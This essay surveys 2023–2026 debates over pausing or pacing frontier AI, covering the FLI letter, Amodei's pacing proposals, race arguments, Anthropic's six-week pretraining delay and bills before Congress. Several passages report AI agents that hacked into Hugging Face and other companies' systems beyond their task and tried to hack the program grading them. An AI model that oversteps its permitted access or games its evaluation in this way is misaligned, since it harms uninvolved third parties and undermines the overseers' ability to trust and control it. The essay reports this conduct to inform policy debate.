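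The more damage one violation can do, the more reliably a limit on research has to hold. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a worldwide norm by editing the genes of human embryos, and three children were born from them. A court sent him to prison for three years, and there have been no confirmed cases since. The norm survived because the harm was limited to those three children. If one laboratory released a mirror bacterium and it spread as critics of the research fear, punishing the people responsible would not contain it.

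## The dispute over slowing the most capable AI systems

Advanced AI has some of the features that made earlier limits last. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and the data centres they need are hard to hide. But outsiders see little of the research inside those companies, and investors, customers and governments have no substitute for advanced AI that they would accept. The industry ignored a call to pause in 2023, but by September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies publicly favoured slowing down.

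### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if companies did not agree quickly. They proposed that laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

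No major company paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July, and by December Google had presented a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Gebru and three co-authors objected that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected harm that AI was already doing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

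Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A supporter of the letter can answer that institutions take longer to build than models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress. Some of the work on those tools, such as drafting laws and agreeing on inspections, could have started in 2023.

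### Amodei's case for pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast a technology's capabilities or use grow, without stopping it. The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

An accident had made the subject more urgent. While trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to prepare.

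On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to slow down. He accepts most of the optimist's argument and believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He disagrees with Andreessen about error correction, because he no longer expects people to understand and control new systems fast enough unless development slows.

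One of his two reasons is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration": progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the independent evaluator METR, discusses the best public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company had already crossed this threshold. A few days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

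Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that one is coming at all. Both can be right about the present, because AI may have doubled the speed of research once without doubling it again, especially if ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

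Amodei's other reason is the Hugging Face breach. The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

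He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which addresses a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. Ten days earlier, Adler had told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The second step is legally risky because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government's help.

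Altman and Musk backed the call within a day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis, as head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment published with the July statement. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called such agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The three men also gave up little by agreeing in principle, since none of them would have to slow down until the others did.

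### Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg

President Trump gave a different answer on 29 September, when he met the heads of the leading companies at the White House. He signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Six companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

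Amodei has acknowledged that the accord has something in common with his first step. The accord is based on the assumption that companies will find and correct their own errors without slowing down. They have good reasons to prevent an embarrassing accident, but a company is most likely to break a voluntary promise when keeping it would mean losing its lead.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, favors a different way of correcting errors. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want a technology to be safe should develop it in the open, where others can examine it. He later argued that talk of catastrophe discourages the investment that would make AI safer. Open scrutiny finds many faults, but it helps less when finding a fault also shows attackers how to exploit it, as the maintainers of open-source software learned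 during Project Glasswing. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, which gives Huang a financial interest in the dispute but does not make him wrong.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies on market incentives for alignment, or making models behave as people intend. The reasoning is that customers don't want an assistant that ignores their wishes, so a company that neglects alignment will lose business. This is persuasive for faults that customers notice and suffer from. But the victims of the Hugging Face breach had not hired the agents, so the harm was an externality. A customer might even be satisfied with an agent that got a better result by breaking into someone else's computer.

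### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics think the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. If every company has to move at the same slow speed, the leader stays ahead and newcomers lose their chance to catch up. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the complaints about the July statement. Other critics said the companies could stop the work themselves.

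Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call for pacing may be sincere but points out that it would also help the leading laboratories. Their models have advanced so quickly that other things have fallen behind, and a slower pace would give the companies time to close those gaps. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

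Some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that cared only about protecting its position would more likely ask for a single weak federal rule and immunity from lawsuits. We cannot tell from a company's motives whether the danger is real, but they are a good reason to have somebody else set the limits and check that companies keep to them, as Karpf argues.

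China could raise a similar objection. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips, and he says a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. Chinese critics can fairly describe this as asking China to accept second place. A deal would probably have to offer China something in return, such as a share of the benefits or easier access to chips for medical and other low-risk uses.

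In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching, Pope Leo XIV asks more broadly who should benefit from AI. After his election in 2025, he said he chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. Catholic social teaching holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. By that standard, faster progress could be acceptable if poor people shared in the gains, but slowing down is no improvement if a few companies still keep them.

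### The race argument

The most common objection to restraint is that it hands the lead to somebody worse. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, yet still gain by going fast whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios used in July. A report described by Fudan University, in Shanghai, likewise concluded that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It therefore proposed that laboratories in several countries stop together under effective verification.

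One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave a numerical example of the argument. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome.

The calculation changes if others might follow. If everyone going slowly would give a 95% chance of a good outcome, a company should stop when it sees more than a 57% chance that its rivals will follow. A company that promised to resume if nobody followed would risk much less. If its failed attempt lowered the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78%, a 12% chance that its rivals would follow would be enough to justify stopping.

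The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends this kind of temporary, conditional pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he argues that critics attack a version in which a company stops for good and dismisses its staff. He would instead move researchers to alignment and products and let the company define the pause in terms of its own projects. He concedes that the strategy is hard to carry out because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing too.

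The figures of 80% and 60% are also doubtful, because the leaders of every laboratory may believe that they are the careful ones, and if they all act on that belief, they will race. The race argument also depends on the type of danger. Who builds the system first matters a great deal if the main fear is that a dictatorship will use AI to dominate others, but hardly matters if nobody can control the system. Amodei's view lies between these, because he thinks a careful developer can make the risk very small.

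This view has shaped Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate.

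Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities, but the American lead over China is too short to provide it. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Either China has to slow down as well or the United States has to lengthen its lead. Amodei supports three bills on chip exports that might lengthen it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research immediately to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would favor resuming research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

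Whether China would agree is unknown. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, "Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety," 2026), though the two governments had just set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After talks with Xi Jinping in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front," December 2026).

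### Whether a pause would ever end

Some people fear that a pause would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge wave of investment. If a pause scared investors away, the money might not come back, and progress would depend only on the slow improvement in chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because without it everyone now alive would die, as people always have.

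Katja Grace of AI Impacts finds this fear baffling. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares it to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes because you might never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will have good reason to return to it.

Supporters of a pause can point to biologists, who resumed their recombinant DNA experiments within a year or so of agreeing to stop. Opponents can point to American companies that stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the 1970s and lost much of their ability to build them. If permanent stagnation and catastrophe are equally bad, a pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of stagnation. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s but recovered both times, which suggests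 that the chance of permanent stagnation is small.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, in which governments allow faster progress when security is good and slow it when institutions cannot cope. Pacing avoids part of the problem because the work never stops. But he warns that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.

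An accelerationist can also favour pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts the military saying "slow is smooth and smooth is fast", which means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose time fixing them. OpenAI lost time in this way because of the Hugging Face breach. A worse accident might cause a much longer delay if the public turned against AI, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. On this view, a moderate speed limit brings the benefits of AI sooner. The argument fails if the accidents would be minor, or if companies could avoid them without slowing down.

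### A six-week delay with a three-day effect

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before its developers train it to solve problems and behave as they want. The company planned to use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news the same day. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

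The AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland says the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because the six-week figure is only the delay to the start of one training run.

The delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods with help from existing models. The large run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn in the meantime.

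The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If, for illustration, the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one does, the company loses about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days (42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5). If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost much closer to six weeks of progress.

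Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. These waits delay progress more than the postponed run does because they add up with every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
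|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | about 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*For a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The superintelligence estimates come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others from Lifland. All rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not confirm one another. Gould and Bostock explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, gaining a year would require a wait of almost six months for each model.

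The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of models remain before the most dangerous stage, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total at most 12 weeks.

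Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could establish whether the delay was real if the company let them publish what they saw.

A delay can also be useful even if it hardly changes the date. If Anthropic makes its next model much harder to steal during those six weeks, the world is safer whenever the model arrives. The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't include this benefit, which depends on how the company uses the time. The company has moved some technical staff to safety work.

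### How to measure the pace

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing a speed limit on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means a better model. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The cap would move as the evidence improves, much as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

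Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's record of falling loss. But he warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at science and programming, so a company could obey the limit and still make its models far more capable.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly because it could not predict words such as "zero", but it might still be extremely capable. They think a limit on loss would be good but that other methods would work better. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, since that would also slow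 the work that Anthropic's delay does not affect.

### The bills before Congress

"Most adults think AI is developing too fast", a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. The result is poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, since few respondents study the subject, but it weakens the claim that only industry insiders and a few campaigners want restraint. It doesn't show what people would give up for a slower pace or which of the proposals in Congress they would support.

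None of the four main proposals had become law by early December. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. Reason described the fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026).

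| Proposal | What it would slow or forbid |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Models that the government finds dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model until the government approves it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities if the government decides to limit it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, systems with certain "precursor" traits and, during a pause, advanced AI development in general |

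The FRONTIER Act stays closest to the default assumption, because companies could go ahead unless the government found a reason to stop them. The MONITOR Act would treat advanced models more like new medicines. But Amodei worries mainly about what companies do with a model before releasing it. A rule about releases would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act draft is closest to Amodei's plan, and it is the only one of the three regulatory proposals that would let the government directly limit the growth of capabilities. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, a rule that would have covered the victims of the Hugging Face breach. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, while Amodei fears that a far more destructive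 swarm of agents could be possible within 6 to 12 months of his September essay.

The Sanders and Casar bill rests on the premise that superintelligence is too dangerous to build at any speed. Critics object that its list of precursor traits is so broad that it would outlaw systems people already use, sacrificing known benefits to prevent an uncertain harm. Casar has since named a ban on recursive self-improvement as a narrower goal for the next Congress. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, so such a law would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary help with research. Amodei wants to ban only the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement, and to require waiting periods for the rest.
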